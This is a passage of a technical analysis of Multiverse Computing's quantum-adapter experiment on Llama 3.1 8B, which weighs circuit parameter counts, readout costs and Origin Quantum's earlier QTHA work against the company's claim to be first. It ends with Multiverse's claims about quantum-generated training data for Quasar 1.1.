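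The circuit would need at least 523,776 angles to reach every rotation. That is more than 52,000 layers at ten angles per layer, and so many angles would eliminate the saving in parameters.

A small set of rotations may still be enough if it includes useful ones, but the SmolLM2 results don't show that it does, because those adapters used full Cayley matrices with all their parameters. Replacing each of the 210 full-width rotations with a 2,000-angle circuit would leave about 420,000 parameters instead of 39.8 million. The three-qubit blocks had nearly the same number and scored 34.38, compared with 29.94 for the full-width rotations. For most block sizes in that study, the number of parameters predicted the score well, so compact circuits might recover far less than the full rotations did. They might also beat the three-qubit blocks, since a circuit can mix every number in the list with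 every other. The researchers could test this by training the 2,000 angles directly in a simulation, which is easy with 10 qubits.

### The same angles on an ordinary computer

An ordinary computer can store a rotation as 2,000 angles too. It then applies the gates one after another to the list of 1,024 numbers. A gate that turns one qubit by an angle works on 512 separate pairs of numbers, and rotating a pair takes four multiplications:

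$$a' = a\cos\theta - b\sin\theta, \qquad b' = a\sin\theta + b\cos\theta .$$

That makes 2,048 multiplications per gate and about 4.1 million for the whole circuit, roughly as many as Llama's value projection takes. The CZ gates only change signs. Multiplying by the whole circuit's 1,024 × 1,024 matrix would take a quarter as many multiplications, but the program would have to store about a million entries instead of 2,000 angles.

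The ordinary computer that controls the quantum processor still has to keep the angles in memory, because it needs them to set the pulses for each gate.

Simulation becomes impractical at around 50 qubits, because there are too many amplitudes to store. Llama 3.1 8B represents each token with a list of 4,096 numbers, which fits in 12 qubits. The 405-billion-parameter version uses 16,384 numbers, which fit in 14. Even the lists for all 128,000 tokens of the longest text that Llama accepts, about 524 million numbers, would fit in 29 qubits, still below the limit of about 30 that Monaco and colleagues give for exact classical simulation. A model with lists that filled 50 qubits would need about a million billion numbers per token, and ordinary chips would have to process them in all the frozen layers.

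Other researchers already use circuit-like structures to save parameters on ordinary chips. Koike-Akino, Tonin and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum-PEFT*, train the angles of a simulated quantum circuit. They use two such circuits to build an update that they add to a weight matrix, as in LoRA. For a list of $N$ numbers, each circuit has

$$(2L+1)\log_2 N - 2L$$

angles, where $L$ counts pairs of layers. With $N = 1{,}024$ and $L = 100$, this gives 1,810, so it is nearly the same size as the circuit in Multiverse's example.

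In practice, the team found that one pair of layers was enough. On five language-understanding tasks with DeBERTaV3, a small language model, Quantum-PEFT averaged 86.42 with 13,000 trained parameters, while LoRA averaged 86.12 with 330,000. QuanTA averaged 85.55 with 93,000. It is a classical method that arranges the list as a grid with several axes and applies small matrices to a few axes at a time, much as quantum gates act on a few qubits.

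The butterfly structure in BOFT, which rotates small groups of numbers in several stages, gives a similar saving without reference to quantum circuits. For 1,024 numbers, ten stages of 512 pairs need 5,120 angles and make every output depend on every input. Liu and colleagues describe this as trading computing time for memory. They also tested how closely such structures approximate random rotations of 512 numbers. Nine stages of pairs, with 2,304 parameters, came closer than a single stage of blocks of 16, with 3,840.

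Like the quantum circuit, a single butterfly matrix can produce only some rotations. Liu and colleagues give a construction that produces all rotations of 512 numbers by multiplying 1,022 butterfly matrices together.

The method in *Group and Shuffle* (Gorbunov, Yudin and colleagues, 2024) rotates the numbers in groups, reorders the list so that each new group contains members of many old ones, and rotates again. With groups of 32, it needs two stages to mix all 1,024 numbers, while a butterfly needs six.

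The table compares ways to describe a rotation in which all 1,024 numbers can affect one another.

| Description | Free parameters |
|---|---|
| Cayley transform of the whole list | 523,776 |
| Group and Shuffle, two stages of 32 blocks | 31,744 |
| Butterfly, ten stages of pairs | 5,120 |
| Multiverse's example, 200 layers on 10 qubits | about 2,000 |
| Quantum-PEFT circuit with $L = 1$ | 28 |

All five run on an ordinary chip, so Multiverse would have to show that its circuits predict text better than classical structures of the same size. Even if they did, an ordinary computer could run them.

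### Loading and reading a longer list

A wider block also makes it harder to get the numbers into and out of the quantum processor. A list of 4,096 numbers, scaled so that their squares sum to one, has 4,095 free values, so a circuit that can load any such list needs at least 4,095 adjustable angles. The rotation, with 200 layers on 12 qubits, would have about 2,400. Loading would therefore take more adjustable gates than the rotation, and the ordinary computer would have to calculate new loading angles for every token.

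The computer scientist Scott Aaronson warned in his essay "Read the fine print" that loading data and reading out answers can use up the time that a quantum algorithm saves. Markidis (2026) observes in *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* that many analyses still leave out the resources needed to load the data. For large inputs, loading can shrink the expected advantage or cancel it.

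For reading, the error formula for groups of four extends to longer lists. With $d$ numbers instead of four, the squared errors after $N$ shots add up to $(d-1)/4N$. The typical error $\varepsilon$, as a share of the list's length, and the number of shots needed to reach it are therefore

$$\varepsilon \approx \sqrt{\frac{d-1}{4N}}, \qquad N \approx \frac{d-1}{4\varepsilon^2}.$$

The number of shots needed for a given accuracy grows almost in proportion to the width of the block. Matching the accuracy that blocks of four numbers reach with 8,192 shots would take about 2.8 million shots for a block of 1,024 numbers and 11.2 million for a block of 4,096.

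In the Llama experiment, a single circuit ran at about 2,000 shots per second. At that rate, 11.2 million shots would take about an hour and a half per token. The chip has room for up to 13 copies of a 12-qubit circuit, which would cut the time to seven minutes. That is still more than twice as long as the small blocks took, even without counting compilation time. An ordinary computer could simulate the 12-qubit circuit exactly in a small fraction of a second, using about 20 million multiplications.

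Copied signs would also do more harm in wide blocks, as they did with the full-width rotations in SmolLM2. Measuring the true signs would take more runs.

### Keeping the data in quantum form

The researchers could reply that a future system could load the data once, perform many operations on the qubits and measure only the final result, instead of reading out every list. Seventeen qubits have enough possible readings to cover Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so in principle a single measurement could pick the next token.

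This would avoid most of the readout overhead, but it wouldn't work with Llama as it is. Quantum gates rotate amplitudes, but Llama's layers include steps that no rotation can perform, such as calculating attention weights. The frozen weight matrices aren't rotations either, and the circuit would need a way to load their eight billion numbers. Attention also reuses the values of earlier tokens for each new token, but measuring a quantum state destroys it, and quantum mechanics doesn't allow copying an unknown state. The researchers would probably have to design a new kind of model instead of adding an adapter to an existing one.

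The best evidence that such a design could save memory comes from Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*. They proved that, for certain tasks with very large datasets, ordinary computers need exponentially more memory than a small quantum computer to reach the same accuracy. These tasks include sorting items into two classes and finding the main pattern in a dataset.

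Their method takes one data sample at a time, applies a small gate that depends on it, and then discards the sample. The combined effect of these gates replaces the stored dataset. Final measurements produce a compact model that an ordinary computer can use. In simulations with film reviews and data on gene activity in cells, fewer than 60 error-corrected qubits replaced ordinary memories at least ten thousand times as large.

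This result is about saving memory, which Multiverse also hopes to do. But the saving depends on the dataset being too large to store, and the adapter's 4,096 numbers are already in an ordinary computer's memory. The method also has to process a number of samples roughly proportional to the size of the problem, so loading the data still takes time. Zhao and colleagues don't apply the method to generating text.

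The method is also far from practical. According to Markidis, the quantum state has to survive while all the samples arrive, and the processor must accept new data during a run. Current services mostly take complete circuits and return results afterwards, so Markidis tested a version that prepares the circuits in advance, using it to match DNA sequences. This version loses the proven memory advantage because an ordinary computer has to build and store the circuits. The circuits were also still too long for current quantum computers.

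### The adapter as a 12-qubit operation

Aizpurua and colleagues also argue that the trained adapter has a structure that short quantum circuits can't match. For this analysis they treat its 4,096 × 4,096 matrix as a single operation on 12 qubits. Ten of the qubits give the number of the block, from 1 to 1,024, and the other two give the position within it. They then write the operation as

$$U = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k\, A_k \otimes B_k ,$$

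where each $A_k$ acts on the ten qubits, each $B_k$ acts on the two, and $\sigma_k$ is the weight of the term. The smallest possible number of terms, $r$, is the operator Schmidt rank. A rank of 1 means that the two parts don't interact. For the adapter, this would mean that every block applied the same rotation, up to a constant factor. The maximum is 16, because the $B_k$ are 4 × 4 matrices with 16 entries each.

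The adapter has rank 16, while a circuit with a single layer of two-qubit gates has rank 1. The researchers conclude that the adapter belongs to a different class from ordinary layered circuits.

A rank of 16 is easy to reach, though. For a block-diagonal matrix, the rank is the number of independent blocks, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Sixteen random rotations would almost certainly reach it, and the adapter has 1,024. In the researchers' comparison, random blocks also have rank 16.

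The weights $\sigma_k$ are more informative. The largest is 0.953, and its square is 91% of the sum of the squared weights, so one term close to the identity dominates. The entanglement entropy, which measures how evenly the weight is spread over the terms, is 0.69 bits out of a maximum of 4.

The single-layer circuit has rank 1 because of where the researchers divide the qubits. The gates in that layer join qubits 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on up to 11 and 12. The division falls between qubits 10 and 11, which no gate joins. Shifting the layer by one place would put a gate across the division and allow a rank of up to 4. In the researchers' tests, circuits with two layers had rank 4 and circuits with four layers had rank 16.

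The quantum processor ran 1,024 separate two-qubit circuits for each token and never carried out the 12-qubit operation. No gates connected the 64 qubit pairs that shared the chip. The block number was a label in the ordinary computer's program and was never stored in qubits.

To perform the whole operation, the processor would have to load all 4,096 numbers into one state and use ten qubits to select which of 1,024 rotations acted on the other two. A circuit for this would need at least 6,144 adjustable angles, or 512 layers with one angle per qubit. The researchers' comparison with a single-layer circuit does not account for the additional layers.

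The two-qubit blocks entangle their qubits, typically with about 21% of the entangling power of a CNOT gate, but two entangled qubits still have only four amplitudes. Even strong entanglement among many qubits doesn't guarantee that a calculation is hard for an ordinary computer. Schuster and Elben (2026) explain in *Probing the classical complexity of quantum dynamics experiments* that newer classical methods can often predict the average result of a measurement by tracking only local information, even when the full quantum state is highly entangled.

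### A physics simulation with a stronger claim

IBM's *Quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* defines quantum advantage as a calculation that classical computing cannot do alone and whose result researchers can rigorously validate. On 30 July 2026, IBM announced three experiments that it says meet this definition. It ran one of them with Algorithmiq, a quantum software company in Milan.

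*Observable Estimation in the Absence of Classical Verification* (Barron, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes that experiment. The researchers simulated a material in which information spreads quickly through some regions and slowly through others. The circuit ran the simulation, slightly disturbed some of the qubits, and ran it backwards. The researchers then measured how much of the original signal returned. They used a Heron processor, from the same family as the one in San Sebastián, but they used it very differently.

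| | Quantum adapter | IBM and Algorithmiq's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Qubits in one connected circuit | 2 | 56 |
| CZ gates in that circuit | 3 | 1,488 |
| Input | four new numbers for each group | simple starting states |
| Result | 4,096 numbers per token | one average per setting |
| Shots | 8,192 per circuit | 3.2 million per setting |
| Exact classical calculation | 16 multiplications per group | out of practical reach |

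The simulation avoids the problems of loading and readout because it starts from simple states and ends with a single number. The processor took about 45 minutes for each strength of the disturbance.

The researchers compared the result with two leading classical methods. One used about 160 hours of GPU time for each version of the material, and the other used about 290 hours of CPU time. Each method agreed with the quantum result at one end of the range but not at the other, and in between, both disagreed with it and with each other. Without a reliable classical answer to check against, Barron and colleagues changed the noise and repeated the experiment on other processors. The raw signals varied by a factor of two, but after correction they differed by no more than 0.03.

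This supports the result but doesn't prove that no classical method can match it. IBM (2026) reported that none had done so reliably across the full range in the eight months since the problem appeared on a public tracker. Earlier claims of quantum advantage have often weakened with time. *QSim-Arena* (2026) lists two experiments in which better classical methods later narrowed the reported advantage. One used 127 superconducting qubits, and the other used up to 567 qubits of a quantum annealer, a machine that changes its qubits gradually instead of applying a sequence of gates.

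Another 2026 experiment simulated the Fermi–Hubbard model, which describes interacting electrons on a grid. The best classical method in the original comparison took about 1,000 seconds to calculate one of the measured quantities with the same accuracy. *Fast classical simulation of ‘Fast, accurate, high-resolution simulation of large-scale Fermi-Hubbard models’* (2026) reports calculating that quantity in 51 seconds on one graphics chip, and all 7,260 quantities in under 166 seconds on at most 120 chips.

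## Earlier quantum runs, the claim to be first, and later use

Aizpurua and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, they are the first to show "end-to-end quantum enhancement" of a "production-scale", "widely-deployed" language model. They add that the run used superconducting hardware and that the model generated text. In their introduction, they also specify that the model was pretrained.

Most of these qualifiers exclude some kind of earlier work:

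- "Production-scale" and "widely-deployed" exclude small models that nobody uses outside research.
- "Pretrained" excludes models that researchers train from scratch for a quantum experiment.
- "Superconducting hardware" excludes simulations, as well as other types of quantum computer, such as those that use trapped ions.
- "Text generation" excludes classifiers, which only sort text into categories.

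"End-to-end" is less clear. It seems to mean that the quantum processor ran the adapter for every token, from the start of the question to the end of the answer. It can't mean that the processor ran the whole model, because ordinary chips did nearly all the work, and it can't include training, which also took place on ordinary chips.

### The comparison with factoring 15

Aizpurua and colleagues compare their experiment to one from 2001 that ran Shor's algorithm using nuclear magnetic resonance, the technique behind MRI scans. Seven atomic nuclei in a molecule served as the qubits, and radio pulses acted as the gates. The 2001 experiment settled whether Shor's algorithm could run on a real machine, and the researchers write of their own experiment, "The analogous question for quantum AI is now answered".

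An ordinary computer could do the calculation in either experiment instantly. But before the 2001 experiment, nobody had run Shor's algorithm on any machine. By 2026, two-qubit circuits had long been routine, so nobody doubted that a quantum processor could rotate four numbers. The open question was whether a large language model could use a quantum processor's output while generating text. The comparison therefore holds only if no one had already answered that question.

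### Origin Quantum's experiment in 2025

Researchers at Origin Quantum, a company in Hefei, China, reported a similar experiment in March 2025, 14 months before Multiverse's paper. In *Quantum-Enhanced LLM Efficient Fine Tuning*, Kong, Li and colleagues (2025) adapted two models of about seven billion parameters, Qwen2-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They ran the quantum part on Origin Wukong, a 72-qubit superconducting processor.

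Their method, quantum tensor hybrid adaptation (QTHA), adds an update to the output of a frozen weight matrix, as LoRA does. Instead of LoRA's two thin matrices, it uses a longer sequence of steps:

1. A chain of small tables, like those in CompactifAI, shortens the list of numbers entering the layer.
2. A small classical layer turns the result into one number per qubit.
3. A quantum circuit turns each qubit by an angle that depends on its number, then applies trained rotations, some of which link two qubits.
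4. The processor measures each qubit repeatedly and returns an average, counting a reading of 0 as +1 and a reading of 1 as −1.
5. An ordinary computer mixes these averages with the numbers that went into the circuit.
6. A second classical layer and a second chain of tables expand the mixture to the length of the matrix's output.

The fifth step is a weighted sum,

$$\tilde O = W_q\,O_q + W_c\,O_c ,$$

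where $O_q$ is the list of quantum averages, $O_c$ is the list of classical numbers, and $W_q$ and $W_c$ set how much each contributes.

The averages lie between −1 and 1, so they already have signs and QTHA doesn't need to restore them. But QTHA needs one qubit per number, whereas Multiverse's encoding fits four numbers into two qubits.

Like Multiverse, Kong and colleagues trained their adapters in simulation. They used three datasets, with 300 to 3,000 examples at a time, and compared QTHA with LoRA and QuanTA, the classical method whose structure is based on quantum circuits. This table shows the perplexities.

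| Dataset | LoRA | QuanTA | QTHA, simulated | QTHA on Origin Wukong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling conversations in Chinese | 5.5785 | 5.0758 | 4.8350 | 4.8325 |
| Reasoning examples in Chinese | 2.5235 | 2.4675 | 2.3556 | 2.3550 |
| School mathematics | 1.3355 | 1.3306 | 1.3241 | 1.3237 |

On the processor, QTHA's perplexity was 13% lower than LoRA's for the counseling conversations, 7% lower for the reasoning examples and 1% lower for school mathematics. QTHA had about 300,000 trained parameters for the first two, 76% fewer than LoRA's 1.26 million, and 570,000 for school mathematics, 55% fewer.

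The processor scored slightly better than the simulation on all three datasets, but the differences are at most 0.05% and probably aren't meaningful, since hardware errors shouldn't improve predictions. The errors did little harm, possibly because the circuit contributes little to the output. The classical numbers also bypass the circuit in the fifth step, so the adapter might work well even if the circuit returned useless values. Kong and colleagues don't report results for a version trained without the circuit, which would show how much the quantum part adds.

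They also had the models write answers. For the counseling conversations, they measured how many four-word sequences each answer shared with a reference answer. LoRA scored 14.8, simulated QTHA 16.0 and QTHA on the processor 18.1. On the Chinese reasoning examples, the final answer section was correct in 83% of answers with LoRA, 93% with simulated QTHA and 100% with QTHA on the processor.

These tests used only 30 to 100 examples. The percentages for the reasoning examples all fit a test of 30 questions. If so, the processor answered two more questions correctly than the simulation and five more than LoRA, and a gap of five would occur by chance about 5% of the time. Random variation between answers is a simpler explanation for the processor's higher score than Kong and colleagues' suggestion that quantum noise may make the model's reasoning more robust.

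Kong and colleagues leave out several details about the hardware run, including the number of qubits per circuit, the number of shots and the total time. LoRA's parameter count implies 56 adapters, on two matrices in each of the model's 28 layers. If QTHA had the same layout, 30 texts of 300 tokens would take about 500,000 passes through the adapters. Each pass takes several circuits, because Kong and colleagues use a separate one for each qubit. Multiverse reports 4 seconds per circuit, and at that speed even one circuit per pass would take more than three weeks. Wukong may have been much faster, or it may have run only some of the adapters or tokens.

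### What still separates the two experiments

Multiverse's researchers cite the QTHA paper but list the wrong authors for it. They group it with approaches they describe as confined to simulators, aimed at classification or limited to small-scale language. That description is wrong for QTHA, which ran on a superconducting processor, generated text with seven-billion-parameter models and was small-scale only in its tests.

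| | Origin Quantum, March 2025 | Multiverse, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | Qwen2-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct |
| Superconducting processor | Origin Wukong, 72 qubits | ibm_basquecountry, 156 qubits |
| Text generated with the processor | answers to small test sets | answers to a few questions |
| Perplexity | reported from the processor | simulated |
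| Baseline | other adapters | the unmodified model |
| Circuits and running time | not reported | 1,328 circuits in 4 hours and 24 minutes |

"Pretrained", "superconducting hardware" and "text generation" apply to both. "Production-scale" doesn't distinguish a model with seven billion parameters from one with eight billion. Llama may be more widely deployed than the two Qwen-based models, but that doesn't affect whether the method works.

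The word "enhancement" might distinguish Multiverse's result from that of Kong and colleagues, but it is a weak basis for a claim to be first. Multiverse compared its adapter with the unmodified Llama, while Kong and colleagues compared theirs only with other adapters, so they showed an improvement over LoRA but not over the original model. However, almost any adapter trained on counseling conversations would predict such conversations better than the original model does.

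The remaining term in the claim to be first is "end-to-end". Multiverse's circuit count is good evidence that the processor handled every token of a complete exchange. Kong and colleagues don't provide comparable evidence, but they do report perplexity scores from their processor, which Multiverse doesn't.

Multiverse's claim to be first therefore depends almost entirely on the term "end-to-end". The company may well have been the first to document a complete answer token by token. But Origin Quantum had already reported running a trained quantum component of a large language model on real hardware, and called the work the "First implementation of quantum computing inference for LLM on quantum hardware".

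### Other quantum language models

The other recent experiments are less similar to Multiverse's. In April 2025, researchers at IonQ, an American maker of trapped-ion quantum computers, built a classifier that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative (Kim, Mei and colleagues, 2025, *Quantum Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*). They froze a sentence model with about 110 million parameters and replaced its final stage with a quantum circuit. The best version used 14 qubits and was right 92.70% of the time, compared with 91.44% for the best neural network in the same position. The paper's headline improvement of 3.14 percentage points is over a weaker classical method. The team simulated all the circuits and left hardware runs for later, so Multiverse's description of earlier work does fit this paper.

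In December 2025, Balauca, Balauca and Iftene reported training and running small language models on IBM quantum processors (*Practical Hybrid Quantum Language Models with Observable Readout on Real Hardware*). The vocabulary had 24 words, and the training set had 200 sentences such as "man sees small dog on table". The model reads one word at a time and keeps its memory of the sentence in a set of qubits.

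Guessing at random among 24 words gives a perplexity of 24. The better of the two designs scored 3.47 in simulation, the same as a small classical transformer. It scored 3.86 when an IBM processor ran the circuits after simulated training, and 4.82 when the processor was also used for training. Over five repeated training runs, this design's scores averaged 4.12 and varied widely, so 3.47 was one of its better results.

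Balauca and colleagues also claim to be the first to generate language with a model trained and tested "end-to-end" on quantum hardware. They include training in "end-to-end", so Multiverse's experiment wouldn't qualify. Their model was not pretrained and was far below production scale.

Merlin Research's *Hypnos Q1*, an undated model description, covers a four-billion-parameter model that uses a quantum processor differently. A measurement from an IBM Heron processor replaces the list of numbers that represents one special input token. Merlin Research presents this mainly as a way to link each piece of generated text to a public record of an IBM job.

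### Multiverse's earlier papers

Multiverse's work on quantum language models began with a more ambitious plan, to move most of a weight matrix into quantum circuits. Aizpurua, Lorén and colleagues (2024), in *Quantum Large Language Models via Tensor Network Disentanglers*, start by writing the matrix as a chain of small tables, as CompactifAI does. At a bond dimension of one, the links between the tables carry no information. The chain then needs very few parameters, but it is a poor copy of the matrix. The researchers therefore place a trained circuit on each side of the chain to do the mixing that the links would have done:

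$$W \approx U\,M\,V^\dagger .$$

Here $U$ and $V^\dagger$ are the circuits, called disentanglers, and $M$ is the simplified chain.

The team tested the idea on one 110,592-parameter matrix in the compressed SmolLM2. With the disentanglers, a chain of 36 parameters raised WikiText perplexity by 0.26%. Cutting the original chain to a bond dimension of one without disentanglers raised it by 9.7%.

The saving looks enormous because most of the information has moved into the circuits. In this test, the two circuits were single gates on 10 and eight qubits. General rotations of those sizes have 523,776 and 32,640 free parameters, about five times as many in total as the matrix they replace. The researchers acknowledge that the circuits have at least as many parameters as the matrix, but count them as a quantum resource rather than classical memory. As with the adapter, though, an ordinary computer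 has to store the gate settings.

In *Classical Neural Networks on Quantum Devices via Tensor Network Disentanglers*, Aizpurua, Singh and Orús (2025) tested the method on image recognition using only simulations. They disentangled a layer of 64 numbers from a network that recognizes handwritten digits. One layer of two-qubit gates on each side gave a 62% match with the simplified chain and would need three two-qubit gates on an IBM device. Six-qubit gates raised the match to 96% but would need 4,799 two-qubit gates. Larger blocks in the later adapter similarly predicted text better but needed circuits too long for the hardware.

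The 2025 paper says the 2024 one "outlined" the proposal for language models. The current version of the 2024 paper cites the May 2026 work and reports a run on an IBM Heron processor. The researchers sent some of the disentangler gates to the processor for a single question, "What is 9 times 6?", and the model answered correctly.

The researchers' software for the quantum hardware accepted only two-qubit gates, and in their simulations such gates barely disentangled the matrix, even with 35 layers. The run shows that the model can work with part of a disentangler running on a quantum processor, but it doesn't demonstrate the large reduction in classical parameters.

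The current version also adds a Cayley adapter in front of the disentangled matrix. Trained in simulation, the adapter lowered perplexity by about 0.25% with blocks of two numbers and by up to 1.6% with the largest blocks. The gain was almost the same for all five disentangler designs tested, so it came from the adapter. Multiverse's Llama experiment used an adapter without disentanglers.

### Quasar 1.1

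Four months after the Llama paper, Multiverse used quantum circuits in making a commercial model. It released the model, Quasar 438B, on 2 September 2026 as its first large model, according to Multiverse Computing's *Introducing Quasar 438B* (2026). Multiverse compressed it from GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Each layer of GLM-5.2 contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Multiverse cut the number of experts per layer to 148. The original number was 256 according to one of its posts and 265 according to another, Multiverse Computing's *Inside Quasar 438B* (2026). Multiverse then retrained, or "healed", the model.

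Quasar 1.1, which was healed on a broader set of data, followed on 15 September. Part of the new text came from a hybrid model based on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters. Multiverse Computing says that quantum neural networks replaced a sixth of the hybrid model's layers, which would be eight of 48. The company ran the circuits partly on the IBM machine in San Sebastián and partly on a classical simulation of that machine and its noise.

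Quasar 1.1 doesn't need a quantum computer to run. Any quantum influence on it comes only through the training text.

The announcement doesn't describe the quantum networks. "Replaced" may not be literal, since the company's May summary also described the work as replacing part of Llama, though the researchers had only added an adapter.

The company also does not disclose what share of the healing data came from the hybrid model, or how much of that text involved the real processor. The processor's share was probably very small. At the speed of the Llama run, the machine could handle about 450 tokens a day. Running without a break from the May paper to the release of Quasar 1.1, it would have processed about 59,000 tokens, whereas Multiverse trained the Llama adapter on two billion. Using eight layers instead of one would slow the process further, though shorter circuits or better software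 could speed it up. Multiverse also shared the machine with other users. It had 64 research projects in its first year, according to Gobierno Vasco's *El ordenador cuántico de Euskadi cumple su primer año con 64 proyectos* (2026).

Multiverse reports that Quasar 1.1 improved by 4.3% to 6.2% on three benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, and its answers became 38% shorter on average. It attributes these changes to healing as a whole. The announcement includes no comparison with a model healed without the quantum-generated text, so it gives no evidence that this text helped.

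In the title of its announcement, Multiverse calls Quasar 1.1 "the first AI model using quantum-generated data". That is doubtful, because Quantinuum (2025), another quantum computing company, had announced 19 months earlier that data from its H2 quantum computer could train AI systems. In August 2026, Quantinuum's *Teaching AI with Quantum Data* (2026) described work with NVIDIA and Pfizer in which a transformer learned to design quantum circuits for chemistry. In the body of its announcement, Multiverse claims more narrowly that quantum-generated data had entered its own CompactifAI process for the first time.

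The two companies also mean different things by "quantum-generated data." Quantinuum hopes to train AI on results that ordinary computers can't easily produce, such as data about molecules. Multiverse's data is text from a language model, and Qwen3-30B-A3B can write text without quantum circuits. To find out whether the circuits made a difference, Multiverse could heal two copies of the pruned model, one with text from the hybrid and one with the same amount of text from the unmodified Qwen, and compare their scores.
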